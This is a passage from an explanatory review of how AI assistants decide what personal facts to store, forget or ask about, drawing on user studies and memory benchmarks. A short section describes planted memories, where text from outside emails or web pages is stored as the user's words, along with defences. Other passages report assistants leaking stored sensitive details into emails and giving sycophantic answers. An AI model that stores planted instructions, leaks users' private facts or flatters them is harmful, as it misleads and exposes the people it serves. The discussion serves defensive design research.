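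Negative self-image and emotional vulnerability pose a different problem, because people may reveal them in a passing mood. Some of Xu's participants had told an assistant more than they meant to because they were upset, drunk or short of sleep. Someone who writes late at night that they are a failure may not believe it the next morning, but an assistant that stores the remark can go on treating them as a person with low self-esteem. The notes ChatGPT saved about loneliness and fear of failure come close to what these participants wanted forgotten. Neither note states a diagnosis, so a rule against saving health information might well not cover either.

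Many survey respondents did not regret sharing the information. They had needed advice about a relationship, a legal problem or their sexual health, and the assistant could not have helped without the details. They wanted it to use the information once and then forget it. Xu and colleagues call such information the "negative space" of AI memory, and argue that its usefulness in one conversation does not justify keeping it for the next.

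The survey cannot show how common any of these wishes are, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that it does, because they admitted only people who already remembered wanting an AI to forget something. People who have never looked at their stored memories may have had nothing to report but might object if they looked. Some participants also worried about more than memory. One spoke of information being "ingested by the model", which is a concern about training.

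### People disagree about the same facts

In a follow-up with 15 people, Xu and colleagues tested a prototype that keeps chosen categories out of memory. Four participants blocked all 15 categories, though the prototype had selected them all by default. Others made exceptions. One let the assistant remember their professional background to avoid explaining it again in each new chat. Another was relaxed about race and religion because a stranger could easily learn them. A third pointed out that a writer might want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past for later chapters. An assistant can use categories to recognize facts that deserve care, but these participants wanted different things done with facts in the same category.

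The participants also had trouble getting an assistant with a conventional memory system to forget. When the researchers gave them some information they would not want kept, only three of the 15 found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, and two deleted the conversation, which on ChatGPT or Claude would have left the saved memories in place.

In other studies, some people wanted assistants to remember more. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants valued memory because it saved them from repeating themselves, especially in long or complex tasks. Some said a sense of companionship outweighed their worries about privacy. Some participants kept certain subjects from the assistant altogether, partly because they doubted the company would really delete anything.

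People who use AI for company have a stronger wish to be remembered. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, eight of them about memory. These users felt closer to a companion that recalled shared experiences, and were frustrated when it ignored things they had deliberately told it. Most of their complaints were about when a companion brought up a memory rather than what it saved.

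Some of the participants' comments bear on what an assistant should store in the first place. One participant would have preferred the companion not to keep a passing mood, but added that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough". ChatGPT's 2025 instructions told the model to leave out short-lived facts entirely, with no option to store them temporarily. Another participant objected when a companion treated her as introverted in every situation, although she was sometimes outgoing. She minded the general label, but might have accepted a note that she had felt shy at a particular party.

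Memory can also change what people disclose. In the interview study *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), people gradually told AI companions more as they came to feel that the companions remembered them. Several contrasted this with general assistants, and one, who described ChatGPT as a "very intelligent box", was more careful with it. If general assistants become more like companions, their memory managers will have to make more decisions about intimate material.

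### How far apart are they?

ChatGPT has stored the kinds of things that some people want forgotten, including illness, drug use, money trouble, loneliness and job applications. But it was not necessarily wrong to save each of those notes. Xu's list also includes names, jobs and family members, which are among the facts that people most dislike having to repeat.

Garimella's figures suggest a rough range for the share of ChatGPT's saved notes that users would not want. It would be 0.7% if people minded only the notes in his most sensitive group, and about 35% if they minded everything except notes on preferences, projects and working habits. The true share could fall outside this range, because some people welcome a note about their medication and others would object to one about their hobbies.

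Nobody in these studies showed people their own notes and asked which ones they wanted kept. Dash and colleagues and Garimella had the notes but not the users' opinions of them. Xu and colleagues had users' opinions but did not see their memories, so some incidents may concern things the assistant never saved. The rate of wrongful saves among real users is therefore unknown.

Even less is known about missed saves. The conversations that Dash and colleagues examined include about 21,000 messages after which ChatGPT saved nothing, and no one asked the users whether it should have saved something. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) had 24 students talk to an AI agent on ten days and rate how well it seemed to remember. Such ratings can show that people feel forgotten, but not which facts the agent should have saved.

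## Which facts should be kept, dropped or asked about?

Nobody yet knows how often assistants save things their users would rather they hadn't, but it is still possible to work out how an assistant should decide whether to keep a fact, drop it or ask about it. It should mainly consider how useful the fact will be, how long it will stay true, whether the user stated it or the assistant inferred it, whom it concerns, how much harm it could do if it resurfaced, and what the user has said about memory.

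### What to weigh

The usefulness of a memory is easy to overestimate, because a memory can change an answer a great deal without improving it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one answer in each pair drew on notes about them. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When it was told to work in personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers picked questions where memory made a large difference to the answer, so these results don't represent typical chats.

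A fact's topic is a poor guide to how long it will stay true. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) points out that flu and diabetes are both health matters, but only diabetes will still affect the user next month.

An assistant should be more careful with facts it infers than with facts the user states, because an inference may be wrong and the user may not know the assistant has made it. One person interviewed by Guo and colleagues often confided in an AI companion, which inferred that the person wanted a listener rather than guidance. The person objected, "I do not need him to be a listener." In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, users wanted direct control over what a system infers about them and a say when it creates a memory.

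Storing facts about other people, who usually haven't agreed to it, also risks mix-ups. Another of Guo's participants found that an assistant had put the participant's academic details into materials about somebody else.

A stored memory can harm a user if the assistant discloses it to other people. In a small demonstration, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails for an invented user. Gemini disclosed 71% of the stored attributes to recipients at least once, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversations that led to the emails. The disclosures included emergency treatment after a miscarriage, an immigration status and a family's rejection of the user for coming out as gay.

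When a user has said "don't keep anything about my health," the assistant doesn't need to guess whether to store a health fact. Instructions can also cover how stored information is used or corrected. One of Guo's participants accepted that a companion might remember some things but wanted it to ask before using them, while another mainly wanted to mark stored information as outdated or wrong.

### A simple rule

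*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how software can choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut opened the calendar if the probability was high, asked the user if it was middling, and did nothing if it was low. Horvitz derived the two thresholds by comparing the expected value of each option.

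The same reasoning gives a rule for memory, which is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let q be the probability that the user would object to a memory, B the benefit of a welcome memory, C the cost of an unwelcome one and a the cost of asking. The three options are then worth:

- **Save:** (1 − q)B − qC
- **Ask:** (1 − q)B − a
- **Drop:** 0

An assistant that asks avoids every unwelcome memory if the user answers carefully, but each question adds a burden of *a*. Saving is better than asking when *qC* < *a*, which means *q* < *a*/*C*. Asking is better than dropping when (1 − *q*)*B* > *a*, which means *q* < 1 − *a*/*B*.

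Suppose B is 10, C is 40 and a is 1, so that saving an unwanted fact does four times as much harm as saving a welcome one does good. The assistant should then save the fact when q is below 0.025, ask when q is between 0.025 and 0.9, and drop the fact when q is above 0.9. Maya's diet might have a q of 0.01, her injured knee 0.1 and a remark about an affair 0.95, so the assistant would save the first, ask about the second and drop the third.

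| q | Save | Ask | Drop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 9.9 − 0.4 = 9.5 | 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 | 0 | Save |
| **0.1** | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 0 | Ask |
| **0.95** | 0.5 − 38 = −37.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0 | Drop |

With these numbers, the assistant would ask about a very wide range of facts, because a question does much less harm than a wrongful save. If a rises to 5, it should ask only when q is between 0.125 and 0.5. If a is above 8, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should save the fact when q is below 0.2 and otherwise drop it.

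### What the rule leaves out

Questions may have a larger downside than they seem to, because people stop reading them. The best figures are for a different kind of question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

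Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automatic check, and they concern actions such as shell commands rather than personal facts to remember. But people would probably stop reading memory questions too if they appeared several times a day. Users reject 39% of the plans that the same agent presents for approval, which suggests that they do read some questions, perhaps the rarer and more important ones.

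Careless answers can make asking worse than not asking. If the user approves a share r of unwelcome memories by reflex, asking is worth (1 − q)B − rqC − a. When q is 0.1 and r is 0.8, that comes to 9 − 3.2 − 1 = 4.8, slightly less than the 5 for saving without asking. The user has also nominally consented to the unwelcome memories that are saved.

The assistant does not know q either. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, argues that the right response to an estimated likelihood can depend on where the uncertainty comes from and whether further interaction would resolve it. An assistant might put q at 0.1 for Maya's knee because one user in ten objects to such notes. A single question would settle whether Maya does. But q might also be 0.1 because Maya would welcome the note in an exercise plan and object to it in a letter to an employer. A yes or no in March would then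 settle little, and it would be better to limit where the note can be used.

People's preferences can also be unstable. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. They were judging answers rather than deciding whether to let an assistant remember something, but those decisions may be no more stable.

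Asking can itself be painful for the user, whatever the answer, as with "Would you like me to remember your miscarriage?" Guo and colleagues recognise that asking permission can be an unwanted reminder, and propose a question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal the content. That works for a memory the user already knows about, but it is harder at the time of saving, because nobody can properly agree to a note that the assistant won't describe. One possible compromise is to ask about the whole conversation, such as whether to keep anything from it. Without that compromise, an assistant should sometimes drop a fact that the simple rule would have it ask about, because the facts that do most harm when saved wrongly are often also the most awkward to ask about.

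### The cost of keeping too much

Recent research on over-personalization suggests that even notes nobody would object to have a drawback, because they affect answers to unrelated questions. The rule doesn't account for this, so it favours saving a trivial fact, such as a user's favourite font, for even a tiny benefit.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides over-personalization into irrelevance (bringing up personal details the question does not call for), repetition (giving much the same answer to different questions) and sycophancy (deferring to the user's beliefs over the facts). On 1,700 test questions, adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The memory systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant, and the models then gave more than twice as much attention to the notes as to the question, after adjusting for length. Some drop was inevitable, since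 a model without notes has no personal details to bring up, but systems that built elaborate summaries and profiles of the user tended to do worse than simple retrieval.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two of these problems. The median model wrongly used memories from one area of life to answer questions about another in 53% of cases, and gave sycophantic answers because of stored beliefs or traits in 97%. These rates are far higher than a user should expect day to day, because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a failure if any of three answers went wrong. When they swapped in memories from other test cases, failures fell by a factor of two to twelve, so the failures depended heavily on which memories were stored.

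An assistant could save freely and filter later. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by passing on only memories that closely resembled the question. A strict enough filter cut intrusions from 50% to zero, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from sorting the notes under headings such as health and work. The best version reduced intrusions by about nine percentage points on average without losing useful memories, though sycophancy hardly changed.

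Filtering therefore helps, but the assistant still has to decide well what to write. Pulipaka and colleagues advise developers to prevent inappropriate memories from being stored or reused indiscriminately. The illustrative rule can reflect this by subtracting a small amount from B for every note, so that the favourite font is stored only if it is useful enough to outweigh the deduction.

### A gate for lasting facts

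Some assistants already use a threshold of this kind. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that keeps talking with the user while it works on several tasks in the background. It stores personal facts in a profile, separate from its record of past tasks. It adds a fact to the profile only if a decision model is at least 0.8 confident that the user either explicitly stated it as a lasting fact or asked the assistant to save it. The check usually takes about a third of a second.

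In the researchers' main example, a user planning a game night sets a $60 snack budget for that evening but wants to keep $40 as the usual limit. Jarvis saves the $40 in the profile and attaches the $60 to the snack task. In a later session, it correctly gives the usual budget as $40. The gate should also keep out remarks meant for someone else in the room, such as "tell him I'll call back". Each profile record has a period of validity, and only an explicit correction can replace the record. Jarvis tells the user that it has saved something only after the system confirms the write.

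This is a sensible defence against clutter and misunderstanding, but the decision model is not estimating whether the user would object. "I have bipolar disorder" is an explicit statement of a lasting fact and could pass easily. (In the illustrative rule, an assistant that cannot ask should save when the chance of a welcome memory is above 0.8. The match with the Jarvis threshold is a coincidence, because the two probabilities are about different things.)

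Jarvis still retains some facts that it keeps out of the profile, because the task store also persists between sessions and the assistant can search it. The $60 budget, for example, is stored with the record of the evening. The researchers tested memory by asking 80 questions about earlier conversations. Jarvis scored 4.19 out of 5 when its decision model selected the records, while a rival system scored 1.45. The test measured recall, not how often the gate lets through a fact that the user would not want stored.

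### Six hard cases

**A gluten allergy** is a lasting fact that matters for every recipe and restaurant, and someone could become ill if the assistant forgets it. The illustrative rule gives dropping a fact a value of zero, which is too high here. But an allergy is also health information, so by default Claude doesn't save it unprompted. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study that asked disabled people how they decide what an assistant should know about their disability, notes earlier findings that people enjoy being remembered but that it also strains their privacy. It seems best to ask one brief question while the user is asking for a recipe, because the purpose is obvious then. The note can also record only that recipes should avoid gluten, without giving the diagnosis.

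**A friend's diagnosis.** Suppose Maya asks how to support a friend who has just learned that he has multiple sclerosis. Maya may be glad for the assistant to remember this, so q is low, but q measures only her objections. The friend would suffer much of the harm if the diagnosis turned up in an email to a mutual acquaintance. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on this problem, lists cleaning information before storage as one possible response. The assistant could record that Maya is supporting a friend through an illness, and leave out his name and the disease.

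Some people will find this too cautious, since we write about our friends in diaries and letters without asking them. But an assistant, unlike a diary, can email what it has stored to other people. Somebody who manages a parent's appointments does need an assistant that remembers the parent's condition. Carers know they need this information, so it is reasonable to rely on them to ask the assistant to save it.

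A novelist's assistant should remember that the heroine lost her brother in a fire. The memory manager has to name the character and the book in the note, because "lost her brother in a fire" could be mistaken for a fact about the novelist. The note should preferably stay with that project, and it has to be updated when the plot changes. One of Guo's participants had moved a story forward by about two years, during which a character's school grades improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. People do sometimes use fiction to talk about themselves, but an assistant that guessed at this and stored the guess would be making the kind of inference that users want to control.

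The assistant should keep a budget for a single game night only until the shopping is done, because saving it as a preference would distort later suggestions. If the user spends $60 on each of five game nights in a row, the usual budget of $40 in the assistant's memory is probably out of date, but the assistant should ask the user before changing it.

A user who writes at two in the morning that he has wasted his life may feel differently by breakfast, so a lasting note of it would be unfair. One of Guo's participants was happily singing karaoke when an AI companion asked "are you okay?" because of the participant's low mood two days before. But a user who comes back the next evening still in distress may be hurt if he has to begin again, and users of AI companions often want continuity between conversations.

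Asking at the time is not much help, because a tired or drunk user is in no state to decide. Asking the next day is better, but the assistant has to keep the remark overnight to do so. A fair compromise would be to store a note of the remark, but nothing about the user's character, and let the note expire within a few days unless the user chooses to keep it. For an assistant that people use mainly for work, dropping the remark is the better default.

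If a user asks an assistant to save a government ID number, such as her passport number, the rule favours saving it because q is close to zero by definition and C covers only memories that the user would object to. C therefore leaves out the main danger, which is that a thief or an unintended recipient gets the number. In the email demonstration by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini protected identifiers much better than other attributes but still leaked about 10% of them.

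The assistant should decline to save the number, explain why and perhaps offer to remember where the user keeps it. She needs the number only a few times a year, and a password manager can hold it more safely. Her autonomy is a fair argument for saving it, since adults may take this risk with their own documents, as they do when they email a passport scan to a hotel. That argument would be stronger if the benefit were larger.

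### When to ask

An assistant that asks before saving gives the user the most control, since it saves nothing without approval. But asking interrupts the user, and the assistant has to explain how it will use a memory before anyone knows. Better timing can make the questions less annoying. Horvitz found that people took longer to accept help with scheduling when they were reading longer emails, and had LookOut wait longer before offering help with those emails. An assistant could similarly finish helping before it asks what to save, and combine several small questions into one.

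A notice after saving, like those Claude shows for sensitive topics, takes less attention than a question but protects only those who read it. Under the illustrative rule, if a notice subtracts 0.2 and the user catches half of the unwelcome memories, saving with a notice at q = 0.1 is worth 9 − 2 − 0.2 = 6.8. That is better than saving silently, at 5, and worse than a question that the user answers carefully, at 8. Once people answer questions by reflex, a notice may well be better than asking. It suits facts that are easy to delete and do little harm before they are deleted.

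The third option is to ask just before the memory is used, as a research system called SP-Mem does. By then the assistant knows the recipient and the purpose, so it can ask a precise question, such as whether to mention Maya's knee in a message to her gym. Guo and colleagues built a procedure for this stage in which the model checks whether each stored item is still valid, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, whether now is the right time, and how far it can support a conclusion. The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks first.

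Two AI judges preferred the resulting answers to ordinary ones, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but they often disagreed with each other, and no users rated the answers. The more basic limitation is that asking when a fact is used doesn't help someone who never wanted it stored. By then it has already been in memory, where it could leak or be used without their knowledge.

These methods can work together. It makes sense for an assistant to ask before saving the few sensitive facts that have a clear future use, and to notify the user about ordinary ones. It should ask again before sending a personal detail to another person, whatever permission the user gave earlier.

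### Forgetting as a decision

Few notes are worth keeping forever. Suppose a user is secretly looking for a new job. At first, a note about her search might have a B of 10, a C of 40 and a q of 0.05, so keeping it is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. Once she signs a contract, the benefit may drop to 1 while the possible embarrassment stays the same. Keeping the note is then worth 0.95 − 2 = −1.05, and the assistant should remove it without waiting to be told.

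Mullick and Tüzün separate three ways a fact can stop being valid: it can expire, a newer fact can replace it, or the user can retract it. They point out that a memory manager that can only add, update and delete has no action for expiry or retraction. In their system, a flight time expires after departure, while a deadline gains weight as it approaches and then expires. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" does not.

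Their system also reduces the weight of facts in retrieval at different rates. Each category of fact has a half-life, the time it takes for that weight to halve if nothing else affects it.

| Category | Half-life | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | 19 days | A new employer |
| **Health** | 12 days | Flu clears up, diabetes persists |
| **Preferences and habits** | 6 days | Sushi replaces pizza as a favourite |
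| **Finances** | 5 days | The rent goes up |
| **Logistics** | 4 days | A flight departs |

These numbers, such as 19 days for an employer, are settings for ranking memories, not estimates of how long facts stay true. The researchers chose them by hand, within limits set by their model. When Mullick and Tüzün used generic rules for tracking time and replacement instead of the categories, the share of correct answers did not change significantly, but the share of invented answers about doubled, from 12.0% to 24.2%.

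Facts that fade or expire are still stored. Mullick and Tüzün's system can hide an old fact from questions about the present and still use it for questions about the past. This helps with "where did I live before London?" but is wrong for an affair that the user has asked the assistant to forget. When a user asks for a fact to be deleted, the system should remove it and any summary that contains it. Guo and colleagues add that if a user says "do not mention it again", the assistant must not hint at the information or use it silently.

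An assistant has no reason to weigh the pros and cons of deleting a memory when a user clearly asks it to, but some requests are ambiguous. "Forget it" often means "never mind", and a user who says "forget about the marathon" may want a different training plan for today or may want the note permanently deleted. An unclear request is one of the few cases where a short question is nearly always worth the interruption, because a deletion is hard to reverse.

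## How can an assistant avoid saving what is false, outdated or planted?

An assistant might save that Maya has a dog when she has a cat, keep a note that was true in March but wrong by July, or save something that came from a stranger's email instead of from Maya. A rule about sensitive topics won't prevent these errors, because they can occur on any topic, however harmless.

### False memories

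Most tests of memory check only final answers, so they cannot show whether a wrong answer came from a bad note, a missed update or a mistake in answering. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested each step separately. They invented 20 users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, generated about 30,000 rounds of dialogue between them and an assistant, and labelled nearly 15,000 facts in the dialogues. After each session, GPT-4o compared what a memory system had stored with what it should have stored.

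The dialogues also contain distractors, which are pieces of on-topic information that a system should leave out of memory. In HaluMem, these are false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies with thanks and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

The table shows results for Mem0 and four other memory systems on the shorter version of the test. The researchers could not score Zep's extraction step because Zep has no interface for reading the memories from a given session.

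| System | Needed facts saved | Accuracy of saved notes | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mem0** | 43% | 61% | 57% | 26% | 74% |
| **Memobase** | 15% | 32% | 81% | 5% | 94% |
| **MemOS** | 74% | 60% | 45% | 62% | 37% |
| **Supermemory** | 42% | 61% | 52% | 16% | 82% |
| **Zep** | – | – | – | 47% | 52% |

Notes that matched a labelled fact scored at least 86% for accuracy, so most of the inaccuracy came from extra notes that matched none. MemOS stored more of the needed facts than any other system tested, but it also accepted over half of the distractors. When the researchers padded the conversations with irrelevant dialogue, MemOS's accuracy fell to 44% and the share of needed facts that Mem0 saved fell to 3%. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, so there is reason for some caution about MemOS's lead.

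At the update step, the systems mostly failed by not making a change. They made a wrong change in about 1% of cases or fewer, but Chen, Niu and colleagues warn that this low rate is not reassuring, because a system that never saved the user's old job has nothing to correct. Among the updates each system made, the share that were wrong ranged from under 1% for MemOS to about 10% for Memobase.

Newer systems do much better. *MemReader* (2026) describes two small models trained to extract memories. On the same test, the larger model made 94.6% of updates correctly and missed 5.1%, and the smaller extracted memories with 95.7% accuracy. The high error rates of 2025 were therefore avoidable. But when people checked more than half of HaluMem's sessions, they judged 95.7% of the content correct, so the test can hardly measure further improvement. Its users are also invented, and real users are likely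 to be less orderly.

Some false notes are easier to recognise than others. *MemGuard* (2026) separates pure inventions, such as "User is a senior PM at Google" when the user never said so, from inferences that go too far, such as recording an anxiety disorder from a remark that only hints at one. A note can also be wrong even if each separate fact in it is right. Maya said her knee had given out and she had dropped the race. If the assistant saves "injured her knee while training for the half marathon", it adds a cause she never gave. For this reason, *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tests whether the conversation supports the full meaning of a memory as well as its separate facts.

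### Outdated memories and OpenAI's "dreaming"

A note can become false without anyone saying anything new. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of its current memory system, gives the example of a user in Singapore who asks where to have dinner. After the trip, the user asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore. The old saved memories could also contradict each other. In an FAQ quoted by the technology site Thurrott, OpenAI describes a user with one note about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle, which is nearly Maya's situation.

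ChatGPT's original memory system wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. Dreaming, a background process, can draw on many conversations at once. Dreaming's first version, in 2025, supplemented the list of saved memories because it was not good enough to work alone. The 2026 version can replace the list. It also takes account of the date, so when a trip is over, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to recommending places near the user's home.

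OpenAI ran three tests on the three generations of memory. The first uses questions that depend on a fact from an earlier chat, such as which flash equipment fits the user's underwater camera. The second measures whether answers respect the user's preferences, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third uses questions whose right answer changes over time. The scores below come from OpenAI's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*. Neither outlet gives a 2024 score for the third test.

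| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories plus first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalling facts** | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| **Following preferences** | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| **Staying current** | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains, though ChatGPT still fails about a quarter of the questions that depend on time. Because the tests score answers, they can't show whether a failure came from the memory or from how ChatGPT used it, which is the weakness HaluMem was meant to fix. They also can't detect a false note that affects none of the test questions.

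The update in the Singapore example could be wrong, because the end of July only means that the planned dates have passed. If the user cancelled by phone and never told ChatGPT, "You went to Singapore" would be a false memory created by the update. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be safer, and would still stop ChatGPT from recommending restaurants there.

Frequent rewriting can also damage notes that were correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that turn their experience of tasks into general lessons. On a series of puzzles, agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or merge their records mostly kept the originals, and they did better than agents that had to merge theirs. Lessons about puzzles differ from facts about people, but a model can also introduce a small error each time it revises a summary of a user's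 life. Because original records pile up without limit, the researchers recommend keeping both originals and summaries, stored separately.

Other evidence is more favourable to background revision. In *MindMemOS* (2026), a dreaming process improved a system's answers about conflicting facts while moving roughly a fifth of its active memories into an archive. An archive lets someone undo a bad merge. According to *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), which presents a competing system, Anthropic's dreaming feature for Claude-based agents has no documented way to recover what it merges or deletes.

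### Planted memories

Assistants read a lot of text that their users did not write, including web pages, shared documents and emails. A planted memory is text from such a source that the assistant stores as if the user had said it. Researchers have shown that outsiders can get false information into an agent's memory this way, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews the attacks and the defences.

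The problem is worse because a planted memory, like any bad note, can affect answers for months. By then the user may have forgotten the web page or email it came from, and the note may look exactly like something she said herself. Deleting the original email may not remove the note, and a background process may have merged it with true facts. An assistant that can send messages or buy things may also act on it.

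### Recording where a memory came from

The basic remedy is to store each memory with a record of who said it, in which conversation or document, and when. The assistant can then give less weight to a claim from an email than to one from Maya. If a document turns out to be malicious, the system can find every memory that came from it.

The source record has to be right, however. *Memory Is a Derivation* found that when the model that writes a memory also cites the evidence for it, the citations are often incomplete. Having ordinary software attach the source automatically is safer, but this becomes difficult when one sentence in a summary draws on thirty chats.

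Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, shows how an assistant can use a reliable record of who was present to decide where a memory may be used. Each memory carries its audience A, the people present when the assistant recorded it. The memory may enter a later conversation with viewers V only if V ⊆ A, meaning that everyone in that conversation was also present when the memory was recorded. Something Maya told her assistant privately therefore stays out of a group chat with her colleagues. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public memories. In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact got into the text that the assistant would have given the model. Liu points out that the rule guarantees this result, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work if, for example, the list of participants were wrong.

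The same rule keeps a planted memory from spreading beyond the people who were present when the assistant stored it. But the memory may still be false, and the assistant's owner can still receive it. Liu also had to withhold merged summaries from everyone except the owner, because the summaries did not record a source for each fact. Summaries like those from dreaming would have the same problem.

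### Writing only from the user's own words

It is much harder to plant memories in an assistant that saves only what the user wrote. This rule would also have kept Mark out of memory in the HaluMem example, since only the assistant had mentioned him. Mistral's rule against saving inferences is similar, as is the line in ChatGPT's 2025 instructions about texts the user wants translated.

The rule can miss useful facts, because users often share them in other people's words. Maya might forward a booking confirmation so that the assistant can keep track of her flight. Her reply "yes, the second one" also means nothing without the assistant's message before it. And pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, so the software cannot always determine who wrote it. A workable version of the rule would let the assistant read everything for context, but save a fact from outside material only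 if the user asks it to or confirms the fact, and record the source with it.

### Checking a memory before saving it

A system can also check each candidate against the conversation. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) has a model judge the candidate K times and saves it only if the average support score is above a threshold τ:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K > τ

This should catch errors that a model makes only some of the time. It is less useful against mistakes the model makes every time, or against planted claims that are actually in the conversation. With K = 5, it also takes 50 more model calls to check ten candidate facts.

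Strict checks also cause missed saves. *Memory Is a Derivation* found that checking memories as they are written rejects valid ones as well as false ones, and that losing the valid ones can affect later tasks. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) instead uses a checker during training, so that the memory manager learns to make fewer bad changes. The researchers report fewer omissions, distortions and inventions.

### Dates, corrections and confirmations

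Adding dates to a memory takes almost no effort. A good entry records when the user said something and, where possible, the dates it applies to, so that "next Saturday" becomes a particular day. The assistant can then work out that a party is over without a background process rewriting the note. But the age of a fact does not settle whether it is still true. A note that Maya avoids meat may well be right after two years, while a note about her knee may be out of date after two weeks.

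Jarvis, the voice assistant with a gate for lasting facts, replaces a record only when the user explicitly corrects it. This protects good records from stray claims in documents and from misunderstandings, such as when a memory manager deleted the record of one dog because the user had adopted another. But people seldom announce corrections. Someone who writes "my first week at the new firm was exhausting" has changed jobs without correcting anything. In HaluMem, missed updates were already far more common than wrong ones, and a strict rule could add to them. The rule makes most sense for facts such as allergies, where a mistaken deletion could be dangerous. For most other facts, the assistant could keep both records with their dates and ask the user which is current when an answer depends on it.

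Jarvis also waits for the system to confirm a save before announcing it. Otherwise, an assistant might promise Maya that it will remember her allergy and then store nothing, and she would have no reason to mention it again. The delay is short if the assistant saves during the conversation. If a background process saves later, the assistant has nothing to confirm yet and should not claim that it has saved anything. A successful save can still store the wrong thing, so the confirmation should show the user the exact words stored.

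## Should a sensitivity classifier or the model's own judgment decide?

A user may not want her assistant to keep a fact even if it is true, current and in her own words. An assistant can screen for such facts in two ways. A sensitivity classifier, which is a separate rule set or model, can label text by category, such as health or religion, and a fixed rule then determines what happens to each category. Or the model can use its own judgment and weigh the context, as ChatGPT had to when its instructions told it to avoid "creepy" details.

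No study appears to have compared the two methods on the same write decisions. Separate evidence on each suggests that a classifier should make the final decision on details with a recognisable form, such as passport and card numbers. On broader subjects, such as health or family, it is better at flagging details than at deciding whether to store them.

### The case for each

A classifier is easier to predict. If Maya has put health on her list, she can expect the assistant to leave her knee injury out of its memory whenever she mentions it. Developers can run the classifier on thousands of labelled messages, count its mistakes and repeat the test after every update. The assistant can also give Maya a reason she can check, such as that it left out a conversation because she mentioned an injury. A participant in the study by Xu and colleagues contrasted this with existing AI memory, which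 would "just kind of do what it wants to do".

Stray wording is also less likely to mislead a classifier that answers a narrow question, such as whether a passage is about someone's health, because the answer does not depend on whether the word "remember" appears. Jarin and colleagues had their invented users paste in text containing phrases such as "remember" or "save this", and then ask for help with an ordinary task. Copilot then stored 25% more personal information, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more, although the users did not want anything saved. The companies do not disclose how these assistants choose what to store, so the test may not have measured model judgment alone.

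The model's own judgment works better when the decision depends on context more than topic. A classifier can detect that a message mentions a miscarriage, but not whether the user had one, is writing a novel about one or wants to know what to say to a colleague. A model that reads the whole conversation can usually tell these apart. It can also save part of a remark, such as Maya's wish for gym exercises, and leave out the injury behind it. It might notice that two harmless notes reveal something private when combined, and it can leave out private matters that aren't on any list of sensitive topics. But nobody can judge whether its decisions are right without knowing what the user wanted.

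### A gate for whole conversations

Xu and colleagues named their prototype FENCE. It uses the 15 categories that they drew from people's accounts of what they wanted an AI to forget, and works in four steps:

1. The user chooses which categories to protect. All 15 are selected at the start.
2. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each message and labels it with any categories that apply.
3. If a label matches one of the user's choices, the whole conversation becomes "vanishing". Nothing in it enters memory, and the app deletes it after a countdown, which is 24 hours unless the user changes it.
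4. A banner names the categories that matched. The user can switch the conversation to "protected", which keeps it in the chat history but out of memory, or to "normal", which lets the memory system save from it.

The assistant can still use everything the user has said for the rest of that conversation.

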